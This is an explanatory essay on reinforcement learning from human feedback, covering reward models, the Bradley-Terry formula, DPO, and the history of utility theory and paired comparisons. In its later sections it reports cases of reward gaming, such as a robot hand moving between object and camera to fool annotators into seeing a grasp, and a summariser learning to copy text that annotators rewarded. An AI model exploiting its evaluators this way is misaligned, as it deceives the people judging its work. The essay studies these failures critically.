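# Human Preferences as Training Signals: The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

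## How a preference becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's choices between its outputs. Developers use it mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots, and for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as whether an answer is helpful or its tone is kind. People compare outputs, and developers fit a scoring function to the comparisons, then train the model further to produce outputs that score highly.

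Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, also needs a score to aim at, and the designer has to supply it in advance as a formula. That works for a board game, where anyone can check who won. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot helping around the house, for which a formula is hard to specify. It also notes that poor formulas backfire, as when some game-playing systems quit early because quitting avoided a penalty. RLHF replaces the formula with people's judgments. The survey counts corrections, advice and written comments as feedback too, but for language models, people usually choose between two texts.

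In February 2025, Nathan Lambert asked two chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. He prints both poems in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. One rhymes in couplets and has its fish chasing sunlight. The other is looser and jokes that a three-second memory keeps every lap of the bowl fresh. The question of which poem is better has no right answer, unlike the question of who is president of the United States, which Lambert offers as a contrast. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the course that goes with the book, makes the general point that developers turn to preferences in such cases. If a maths problem has a known answer, or a program has tests to pass, they can train on correctness instead.

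### From a choice to a score

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on the goldfish question. The request for a poem is the *prompt*, and each poem is a *response*. An *annotator*, meaning anyone who judges model outputs for training, reads both poems and picks one. The *label* records that, for this prompt, the annotator picked poem A over poem B. The label is distinct from the *preference*, which is the annotator's own attitude of favouring one poem over the other. The label is the same whether the annotator picked A because they loved it or because it came first and their shift was about to end.

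Usually an annotator compares two responses, as here. Some developers show more than two at once to collect more preference data each time an annotator reads a prompt. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators chose the best of four texts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses produced 36 pairs.

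The labels go into a *reward model*, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r(y) of response y. It is typically a language model with its last layer, the one that would produce the next word, swapped for a layer that produces the number. The fit itself uses none of the annotators' marks out of ten, only who beat whom, so something has to connect choices to scores. That something is the *Bradley-Terry model*, an assumption from 1952 statistics that the chance of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

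P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of −2 gives 12%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how often one will beat the other.

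The assumption is stronger than it looks because the gaps between scores add up. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats a third poem, C, 70% of the time, the scores imply that A beats C 84% of the time, whatever people actually choose between those two. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

To find the scores, developers minimise a *loss*, a penalty for each label that the current scores predict badly:

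loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 points higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower. If the subtraction were reversed, training would raise the scores of the responses people rejected. Minimising the total loss over all labels finds the scores that make those labels most probable.

Now suppose 100 annotators read the goldfish poems and 70 choose A. If d is A's score minus B's, the total loss is 70 log(1 + e^(−d)) + 30 log(1 + e^d). A gap of zero gives a loss of 69.3. A gap of 3 gives a higher loss, 94.9, because it implies a probability of only about 5% for each of the 30 dissenting labels. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed share, σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = ln(70/30) = 0.85 and a total loss of 61.1.

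The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their scores so that answers written by their annotators averaged zero. The labels also don't determine how scores compare across prompts, because annotators only compared responses to the same prompt. A poem and a piece of tax advice can both score 3 without any annotator having judged them equally good.

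### From a score to a trained model

The model in training, called the *policy*, defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It starts as a copy of the *base policy*, the model as it stood before preference training, which has usually already been trained on example answers that people wrote. In each round of training, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Annotators take no part in this stage, so their preferences reach the policy only through the score. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, ran it on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels attached.

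If the score were the only goal, the ideal policy would give the single highest-scoring response to each prompt, every time. It might also wander into strange text, unlike anything in the comparisons, where the reward model's numbers are guesswork. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and train the policy π to maximise

E[r(y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the policy's responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β is the *tilt strength*. A larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from the base policy to get a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses this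 convention. Many other papers multiply the divergence by β, so their β is the reciprocal of this one. Ouyang and colleagues' setting of 0.02 is therefore a tilt strength of 50.

This objective has an exact solution, and the argument for it is short. Bring both terms under one average, and the objective becomes −1/β times the average of log[π(y) / (π_base(y) exp(βr(y)))]. The bottom of that fraction is not yet a probability distribution, since it does not add up to one, but dividing it by its own sum Z makes it one. The objective is then a constant, (log Z)/β, minus 1/β times the KL divergence between π and this new distribution. A KL divergence is never below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is

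π(y) ∝ π_base(y) exp(βr(y))

where ∝ means "proportional to". Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and then everything shrinks or stretches to add up to one. A real network only approximates this, because it cannot set the probability of every possible text independently.

In the goldfish example, if the two poems are the only possible responses, the base policy writes each half the time, and β = 1, then poem A's weight is 0.5 × e^0.85 and poem B's is 0.5 × 1. The ratio between them is 70 to 30, so the trained policy answers with poem A 70% of the time.

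This match with the annotators' split depends on both the base policy and β, which the developer sets. If the base policy had written A only one time in ten, the same labels and the same β would have raised A to only about 21%. With an even start, a larger β would raise A above 70%, giving the majority more than its share.

The solution can also be inverted to recover scores from a policy. The score of a response equals (1/β) log(π(y)/π_base(y)), plus a constant shared by all responses to the same prompt, so any policy is the ideal one for some set of scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the constant cancels. DPO trains the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop.

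DPO still has a score, but it is implicit in the policy, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Any doubt about what the score stands for applies to DPO as well.

### What goes into the number

The score of 0.85 could arise in at least two ways. All 100 annotators might be torn, each picking A about seven times in ten if asked on different days. Or 70 of them might love rhyming couplets and 30 hate them, and none would ever switch. The labels and the score are the same in both cases, but a developer should presumably respond to them differently.

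A score of 0.85 also doesn't have to reflect annotators' own taste, because they work from instructions. Ouyang and colleagues gave their annotators detailed guidance on what counts as helpful, truthful and harmless, and told them in borderline cases to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The researchers prioritized helpfulness to the user while collecting training data, but told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A conscientious annotator could therefore judge the same pair of responses differently at each stage, even if their own preferences stayed the same.

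Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the instructions given to annotators can also affect how the finished model behaves. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT produced a list of possibilities and a disclaimer that the outcome could not be predicted accurately, even though the pumpkin would very likely explode. The researchers thought this hedging came partly from their request that annotators reward humility about what one knows. They ran no experiment to separate that cause from others, so their explanation remains a guess, though they had written the instructions themselves.

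The score also depends on the interface annotators use and on how designers treat undecided annotators. Lambert shows a range of interfaces from real projects: a thumbs up or down, two answers side by side, a scale with "about the same" in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no middle, which forces annotators with no preference to pick a side. Suppose 42 annotators prefer poem A, 18 prefer B and 40 have no preference. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties from the reward model's data. Here, that would leave A with 42 of 60 votes, or 70%, which again gives a gap of 0.85. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* instead split a tie evenly between the two options, which would give A 62% and a gap of 0.49. The gap is more than two fifths smaller, even though the annotators' opinions are the same.

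The last ingredient is *aggregation*, the way the fit combines different people's judgments. To save money, the InstructGPT project had most comparisons labelled each by a single contractor, so the reward model had to pool one person's verdict on a poem with another person's verdict on a similar one. Where several contractors judged the same material, they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. With mostly one label per pair, researchers cannot tell from the data which disagreements were mistakes and which were settled differences of opinion. The researchers had also hired contractors partly on how well their answers matched the researchers' own. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their model reflected the preferences of a particular set of annotators, as shaped by the instructions they received, the fact that they were paid, and who was paying them.

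So one number reflects what annotators value, what the developer told them, how the interface presented the choice, and how the fitting process combined the judgments of people who disagreed. No one can separate these influences afterwards from the number alone. Better records might make that possible, such as several labels per pair with a note of who gave each one and under which instructions.

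A common name for this mixing is "entangled preferences", a phrase from the earlier title of a 2023 paper by Lambert, Gilbert and Zick. The paper is now titled *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, although Lambert's textbook chapter still lists it under the old title. The current text does not formally define entanglement, so the phrase is best taken as a loose description, without a precise test for when preferences are entangled.

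There are four competing views of what the number represents. The usual mathematics assumes that labels are noisy readings of a standard that everybody roughly shares, so the 30 people who chose poem B were mostly making errors. A second view is that the number is the result of a vote, which those 30 people lost. Halpern and colleagues show that under ideal conditions the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses exactly as the Borda count, an old voting rule, would. A third view is that the number is an average that discards useful information about how readers differ, when different readers might be better served by different poems. Finally, some critics think that preferences are the wrong thing to train on, however carefully anyone collects and combines them.

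## The ideas behind it: utility, reward and choice before machine learning used them

Most of the ideas in RLHF are older than machine learning. Philosophers and economists used numbers to represent what a person wants, engineers built systems that maximise a number, and psychologists turned choices between two things into scores. Each group meant something different by "better". *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces much of this history and argues that RLHF adopted these fields' assumptions along with their tools.

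### Utility: what one person would choose

Lambert and colleagues begin with the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662, which advised readers to consider both how good or bad an outcome is and how likely it is. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, later proposed weighing pleasures against pains, so that "better" meant more pleasure on balance. Frank Ramsey's essay *Truth and Probability*, published in 1931, based measurement on bets instead of feelings. The gambles a person accepts or refuses show how strongly they want the prizes and how likely they think they are to win them.

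In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern turned this into a theorem about one person choosing between gambles. A gamble gives each possible outcome some probability, and a certain outcome is a gamble with probability 1. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
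- Continuity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B.
- Independence: if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same either way. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.

If someone's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that they prefer one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. We can also use gambles to find u. Suppose a reader likes the rhyming goldfish poem best, the joking one second, and no poem least. We can set u at 1 for the rhyming poem and 0 for no poem, then offer the reader a choice between the joking poem for certain and a gamble that gives the rhyming poem with probability p and no poem otherwise. If the reader is indifferent at p = 0.8, the joking poem has a utility of 0.8.

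The zero and unit of each person's utility scale are arbitrary, which is why the theorem covers only one person's preferences. Suppose Ann's utilities are 1 for poem A and 0 for poem B, and Bob's are 0 and 2. B has the higher total, 2 to 1. Multiplying Ann's numbers by ten leaves her preferences unchanged, but now A has the higher total, 10 to 2. The axioms don't determine the multiplier. Adding utilities across people requires a further assumption that they are comparable, which the economist John Harsanyi was willing to make. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns the difficulty of combining people's rankings.

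Lambert and colleagues write that the theorem lets designers, in theory, build a function from preferences, and then list reasons to doubt that it applies to RLHF. People's measured preferences may be intransitive, they drift, and they depend on how a screen displays the options. Another problem remains even with one perfectly consistent annotator. RLHF maximises the average score over the responses a policy might give, and that average tracks someone's preferences between gambles only if the score is a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. But annotators compare two finished texts and never choose between a certain text and a gamble. The size of the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores comes from how often people pick one text over the other, which is different evidence from the odds they would accept in a gamble.

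### Reward: a goal somebody has already set

The word "reward" came from experiments on animals. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes and timed their escapes. The cats first found the latch by accident, then found it faster on later trials. Thorndike generalised this into the law of effect, which is that an animal tends to repeat an action that has led to something satisfying. B. F. Skinner later studied the same process with rats that pressed levers for food. The experimenter alone decided which actions earned food.

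Control engineers, who design systems such as autopilots, had a different starting point. In 1957 the mathematician Richard Bellman published work on decisions that unfold step by step, where each action brings an immediate reward and also changes what is possible next. His equation defines the value V of a situation s as the most total reward one can expect from there:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

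R(s, a) is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and γ, the discount factor, sets how much future rewards count. Suppose a machine can collect 1 point now and stop, or wait one step and collect 2. It should wait if γ = 0.9, because waiting is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, but take the 1 point now if γ = 0.4, because waiting is then worth only 0.8.

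"Better" here means more total reward, and the equation contains no check on whether R was worth pursuing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts two research cultures. Control engineers typically take the objective as given and work on reaching it, while many economists work on inferring the objective from people's behaviour and get the best policy as a by-product. RLHF combines the two approaches, since developers first infer an objective from labels and then pass it to algorithms from a tradition that treats objectives as given.

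The animal and engineering traditions met in the 1960s, when engineers adopted the term "reinforcement learning". Later methods, such as temporal-difference learning (1988) and Q-learning (1992), estimated values from experience, without needing the probabilities in advance. Lambert and colleagues point out that the prominent successes before ChatGPT mostly came where success was clearly defined, such as winning a board game or flying a drone quickly round a course.

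The language-model version uses little of Bellman's equation. Lambert and colleagues note that developers set the discount factor to 1 and treat a whole response as one action, after which the episode ends. There is no later situation to value, so the second term disappears. The task is then to find responses with a high R, so the result depends entirely on the reward model.

### Comparison: scores made out of choices

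The reward model's own arithmetic comes from psychologists and statisticians who wanted to measure things for which no ruler exists. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published a method in 1927. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he supposed that a handwriting specimen makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and that these impressions form a bell curve around a typical value, S. An observer comparing two specimens picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment. The gap between the typical values then follows from how often the observer picks each:

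S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the two curves, r is the correlation between the two impressions, and x₁₂ is the observed share of choices converted into standard deviations. In the simplest case the spreads are equal and r is zero. A specimen that wins 70% of the time has x₁₂ = 0.52, which in this case puts it 0.74 spreads ahead.

Thurstone wrote that the law applies fundamentally to a single observer who judges each pair many times. He thought it safe to pool the judgments of a group whose members each judge every pair once, "if the group is not split in some curious way". *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, also from 1927, pooled students' judgments of how serious different offences were, a subject on which splits seem rather likely. Thurstone gave 266 students all 171 pairs of nineteen offences, from vagrancy to homicide, and told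 them to underline the more serious one in each pair, guessing if they had to. The resulting scale predicted the students' choices well. For example, it implied that 83% would rate seduction as worse than forgery, and 82% did. But it ranked rape as more serious than homicide, although 56% of the students had rated homicide as worse, because each offence's score also depended on its comparisons with the other seventeen. Thurstone thought the reversal might be noise.

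He called the step from one judge to 266 "a weak point in the argument". He also said that he was measuring seriousness as the students judged it, and that their judgments might be quite wrong by some outside standard. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he wrote that there can be no objective criterion for whether a comparative judgment is correct. The law uses only the proportion of judgments that agree.

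The Bradley-Terry formula first appeared in a paper on chess by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, variously dated 1928 and 1929. Zermelo wanted to rank players who had not all met each other equally often. He treated the better player as the one more likely to win, and the tournament table showed who had won. He gave each player a strength u and set the probability that player r beats player s at u_r / (u_r + u_s), so a player twice as strong as an opponent wins two games in three on average. The logarithms of these strengths are the scores that RLHF uses.

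Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952 for a less clear-cut purpose. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley recalls that his interest began with tests of taste, smell and other sensations, where people judge more easily when given only a few samples at a time. In one of the 1952 examples, two judges each compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first judge chose diet 1 in one of the ten comparisons that included it, and the second chose it in seven. When the two judges' results are pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times, which looks like no real difference.

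Bradley and Terry tested for this by fitting the model once to the pooled data and once to each judge, then measuring how much better the separate fits were. The statistic for differences between diets in the pooled data was 1.1, far below the 6.0 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The statistic for disagreement between the judges was 8.5. The experiment had only thirty comparisons, but it shows two people's tastes cancelling out in a single set of scores.

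R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, derived the formula in 1959 from an axiom about choice. Suppose someone choosing from a menu of three poems picks A 50% of the time, and B and C 25% each. Luce's choice axiom requires A and B to keep their two-to-one odds when C is removed, so the person now picks A two times in three. If choices obey the axiom on every menu, each option has a strength, and the probability of picking it is its share of the total strength of the options on the menu, which for two options is the Bradley-Terry model.

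The axiom can fail in simple cases. Suppose readers split evenly between A and B, and someone adds a copy of A with one comma moved. People who like A will probably divide evenly between the two copies while B still gets half, so the odds of A against B fall from 1:1 to 1:2.

*Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) describes Luce's model as a version of Thurstone's with a different noise distribution. The practical difference is small. In the earlier example of three poems, Thurstone's simplest case predicts that A beats C 85% of the time, compared with 84% for Bradley-Terry. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty derivations of Bradley-Terry, including one from the game of conkers. A good fit therefore doesn't show a developer which interpretation of the scores is correct, because the same formula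 describes a chess player's strength, one taster's varying impressions, and disagreement within a population.

### Why costs, rewards and preferences are different things

In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert describes a historical progression from costs to rewards to preferences. A cost is a formula that an engineer chooses, such as the distance between a robot arm and its target. A reward is usually a signal that a game or an environment returns, such as points. A preference function approximates data already collected from people.

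Multiplying a cost by −1 turns it into a reward, and Lambert concedes that the boundary between the two is loose. No similar operation turns either into a preference. An engineer who penalises distance may have picked a foolish goal but knows what the formula penalises, whereas a preference function can be wrong about what it represents because it is an estimate of something in other people. A cost function also gives the same value for the same situation every time, while a person may answer differently after seeing a hundred similar texts.

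This difference is hard to see once the reward model is finished, because the policy's training algorithm receives a fixed number for each response, just as it would from a game. The vocabulary also obscures it. As Lambert observes in his textbook, "value" means an estimate of future reward in Bellman's equation and a moral principle in discussions of alignment, and papers on RLHF don't always distinguish the two meanings.

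### Two early doubts: Sen and Hirschman

Economists had their own reason to blur choice and preference, because doing so let them avoid making claims about anyone's mind. Older utility theory started from what people prefer and derived their choices from it. From the 1930s, revealed preference theory reversed the order. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, it starts from choices and treats a preference ordering as just a formal description of them.

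The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued against inferring preferences from choices in this way in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). One of his examples was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose both stay silent because they follow a rule against betrayal. Someone who infers their preferences from their choices will conclude that each prefers silence, but each may have followed the rule despite preferring the shorter sentence.

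An annotator who follows a developer's guidelines is in much the same position as the silent prisoners.

A defender of revealed preference can deny any gap between preference and choice by treating "preference" as shorthand for a pattern of choice, but then a reward model only summarises past choices. Even if it predicts the next label very well, the prediction gives no reason to maximise what is predicted. Lambert and colleagues make this point with Hume's guillotine, the principle that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

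Sen later argued that choices can't be judged consistent or inconsistent on their own. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he imagines a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the basket but takes one when there are two. Adding an apple reverses the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, which looks irrational until one learns that the guest thinks it rude to take the last one. An observer needs to know the guest's aims or manners before calling the behaviour inconsistent. The guest's choices also violate Luce's axiom, even though the guest has a good reason for them.

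In the 1984 article *Against Parsimony*, Albert Hirschman doubted that purchases reveal everything a person prefers, because people also have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it, but buying cigarettes reveals only the craving. The other preference becomes visible when the smoker reflects and quits, which is a different kind of change from coming to prefer apples to pears. *“Good and Bad” (not “Good or Bad”)* (2016) finds that later experiments broadly support the complications Hirschman raised, including evidence that people's preferences change when they reflect.

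Lambert and colleagues cite Hirschman for the view that preferences may be prohibitively difficult to measure. The smoker example doesn't establish this, since a researcher could ask separately about the craving and the wish to be rid of it, but it does show that one answer is incomplete. A writer who enjoys praise but wishes they preferred criticism might choose the flattering review of their draft, and a label would record only that choice.

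### What RLHF takes for granted

Lambert and colleagues divide the ideas RLHF inherited into four assumptions, which are explicit premises with a theoretical literature behind them, and six presumptions, which are implicit in common practice.

| | Claim | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption 1 | Human preferences and goals exist | Ancient philosophy |
| Assumption 2 | All of them can be quantified and measured | Utilitarianism and decision theory |
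| Assumption 3 | A higher reward means better behaviour | Animal psychology and reinforcement learning |
| Assumption 4 | Problems of maximising reward have optimal solutions | Bellman's equation and optimal control |
| Presumption 1 | Finite data is enough to reach those solutions in complex settings | Deep reinforcement learning |
| Presumption 2 | Reward remains a sound target even though preferences shift with time and context | Utility theory, as applied to reward |
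| Presumption 3 | Pairwise choices are a suitable basis for human values | Paired-comparison statistics and data collection |
| Presumption 4 | One model can represent many people by aggregating their utilities | Reward-model training, with a disputed idea from economics |
| Presumption 5 | The model contains only the preferences in the collected data | Reward-model training |
| Presumption 6 | Training extracts users' preferences uniformly | Reinforcement learning on language |

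Some of these presumptions are stronger than a developer needs. A developer can train on a few thousand comparisons of summaries without believing that all preferences are measurable, and a policy can improve a great deal without reaching an optimum. Few developers would defend presumption 5, since a reward model starts as a language model with its own biases. Presumptions 2 and 4 are harder to give up, because a developer who trains one policy on one score, using labels that many people gave over several months, relies on both.

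### How much of the family tree is real

The caption to Lambert and colleagues' timeline distinguishes continuous technical development from motivations and conceptual links. The line from control theory to RLHF is well documented. Q-learning builds on Bellman's equation, and *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* trained its policies with standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Citations also connect earlier work on comparisons to RLHF, since the same paper states that its method of fitting rewards follows Bradley and Terry and describes it as a special case of a choice rule due to Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard.

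The link from animal psychology is looser. It supplied the word "reinforcement" and the general idea of trial and error, but Bellman's mathematics did not come from experiments on cats. The link from utility theory is the weakest. The thinkers from the *Port-Royal Logic* to von Neumann and Morgenstern belong to one tradition of thinking about decisions, but no step in fitting a reward model uses the four axioms. Lambert and colleagues say that researchers have shown how to adapt the reinforcement learning framework to the theorem, but that practitioners rarely do so. Utility theory is better understood as a standard for judging RLHF than as a source of it.

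A shared formula doesn't prove influence. The models of Bradley and Terry and of Arpad Elo, who designed the chess rating system, are essentially Zermelo's, but Glickman points out in *Introductory note to 1928* that none of them cited him. They may well not have known of his paper.

The 2023 history by Lambert and colleagues gives oddly little room to the research on comparisons, which supplied the reward model's equation. They derive pairwise preferences from Bradley and Terry in one sentence, and print the loss with the two scores swapped. They mention an extension of Luce's model in passing, but Thurstone, Zermelo and Luce are missing from the bibliography. Thorndike appears only as a student of animal reward, though he also built a scale of handwriting quality. Thurstone identified the equation underlying that scale as the simplest case of his own law.

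Because of this omission, the paper lacks some of the best evidence for its argument. Its objection to Presumption 4 is that one model may not represent many people. Thurstone raised the same concern about divided groups in 1927, and Bradley and Terry had a statistical test for it by 1952. To run a version of that test on a modern preference dataset, a developer would need enough comparisons from each person or group to fit a separate model to each.

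## From simulated robots to chatbots: preference training in practice

Several early systems that learned from human judgments avoided disagreement among judges because each copy learned from a single person. That person judged one task, could see whether it was going well, and worked with a game or simulation whose rules never changed. Researchers gave up these conditions one after another as they moved to harder problems, and almost every time they also changed who decided what counted as good.

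### One trainer at a time

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) asked nine people to teach a program to play Tetris, each training their own copy. After the program placed a piece, the trainer could send it a positive or negative signal. The program learned to predict these signals and chose the placement with the highest predicted signal. By the third game the copies cleared about 66 lines on average, while a comparable program that taught itself needed 120 games to reach 50. The advantage was only in speed, as other self-taught programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their copy further.

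Knox and Stone wrote that behaviour is correct "if and only if the human trainer deems it correct". They expected trainers to raise their standards as the program improved, so a move that earned praise in the first game might not deserve it in the third. They therefore wanted learning methods that give recent feedback more weight.

These trainers gave marks rather than comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the comparison-based version to two groups that independently introduced it in 2011 as preference-based reinforcement learning. In one of the papers, *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, a robot demonstrates a behaviour, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and software uses the rankings to work out what the robot should try next. The researchers had swarms of robots in mind, because an expert can often recognise when a swarm behaves well without being able to demonstrate the behaviour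 or write a formula for each robot.

In *APRIL*, the same group (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) then tried to ask the expert as little as possible by choosing demonstrations whose ranking would be most informative. About 15 rankings were enough to match a rival method that started from an expert's own demonstration. But a formula produced all the rankings in place of an expert. In one test, a simulated cancer treatment, a higher dose shrank the tumour but poisoned the patient. The formula added the final tumour size to the final toxicity and ranked the lower total first.

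Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, considered a similar cancer simulation and distrusted numbers of this kind. They pointed to an earlier study that had scored a patient's death at −60, and called such choices largely arbitrary. Their framework allows two outcomes to be incomparable. If one treatment leaves a smaller tumour and the other leaves the patient less poisoned, the outcomes may be neither better, worse nor equal. A reward model can't express this, because it gives each outcome a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

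### Strangers judge somebody else's goal

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a 2017 collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, mostly used contractors as annotators. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of video clips that each lasted a second or two. A typical comparison took three to five seconds.

Most of the tasks had a true score, which the researchers hid from the policy and used to check its progress. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human labels per task were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. The seven Atari games took 5,500 labels each and gave more mixed results. In the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback beat a standard algorithm trained on the true score, because annotators rewarded any progress towards overtaking, while the score rose only when the car succeeded.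 In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human labels came from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

The method was more useful for tasks that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons between pairs of clips, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a formula for the same trick and got a less elegant flip. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost only $36, for about five hours of work at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

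With contractors, the person judging was no longer the person who wanted the result, so an annotator watching Enduro had to estimate how well a clip served a goal that somebody else had described. This was fairly harmless as long as the researchers could compare the outcome with a game score. Annotators could also press a button to say that they couldn't compare two clips. Fürnkranz and colleagues had made room for such incomparability, but here the researchers left those answers out of the data, so they had no effect on the reward model.

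This work had two notable failures. In one, a robot hand meant to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the annotators. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that annotators could judge depth. In the other, they collected all the comparisons for Pong at the start of training. The resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. The early comparisons had captured only part of good play, and the policy maximised that part. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the policy changes.

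### A claim to neutrality

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed the method as a general way to make AI systems do what their users intend. They assumed that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it's easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. For results too complicated for the user to evaluate alone, they suggested training other AI systems in the same way to help.

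Leike and colleagues also claimed that the approach was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" and to the user's preferences, provided there was enough feedback. Lambert and colleagues reply that whoever builds an application has to specify its ethics and take responsibility for whose preferences it includes. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Leike and colleagues restricted their paper to one system and one user and explicitly set aside the questions of whose preferences should count and how to combine them.

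The claim is mostly right for a single user. A utilitarian and a devout Catholic can each choose the responses they approve of, and the fitting procedure is the same for both, although a single score misrepresents anyone who holds that some outcomes are incomparable. The claim fails when there are many users, because somebody has to make an ethical decision about how much one person's approval counts against another's objection. The 2018 agenda contained no answer to this, and within a few years developers were using the method on labels from dozens of people.

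### Text has no score

In Atari, the researchers could check annotators' judgments against the game, but there is no similar check for prose. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an OpenAI team trained GPT-2, an early language model, on four writing tasks. Two of these involved continuing a passage from a book, one in a cheerful style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for annotators to prefer the trained model's continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

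The other two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and news articles, with 60,000 labels for each. Annotators preferred the model's summary to a human-written one for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers called this "worrisome" because the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news.

The copied summaries were usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each type, 26 of the copied ones were accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. Annotators had been told to penalise inaccuracy and had not been told about copying, which may explain why they favoured copies over that model's summaries, but not why they liked copies so much better than summaries written by people. They even preferred a method that always copies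 the first three sentences to the model trained on their preferences, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news. The researchers suspected that some annotators checked for copying because it is a quick way to verify a summary. They admitted that the annotators were not evaluating the notion of quality they had wanted the model to learn.

The evaluation couldn't have exposed this, because the annotators who judged the finished model came from the same company as those whose labels had trained it. Their approval showed only that the model had learned what the company's annotators rewarded. The labels had also arrived continuously during training, so by the time the company identified a careless annotator, that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model.

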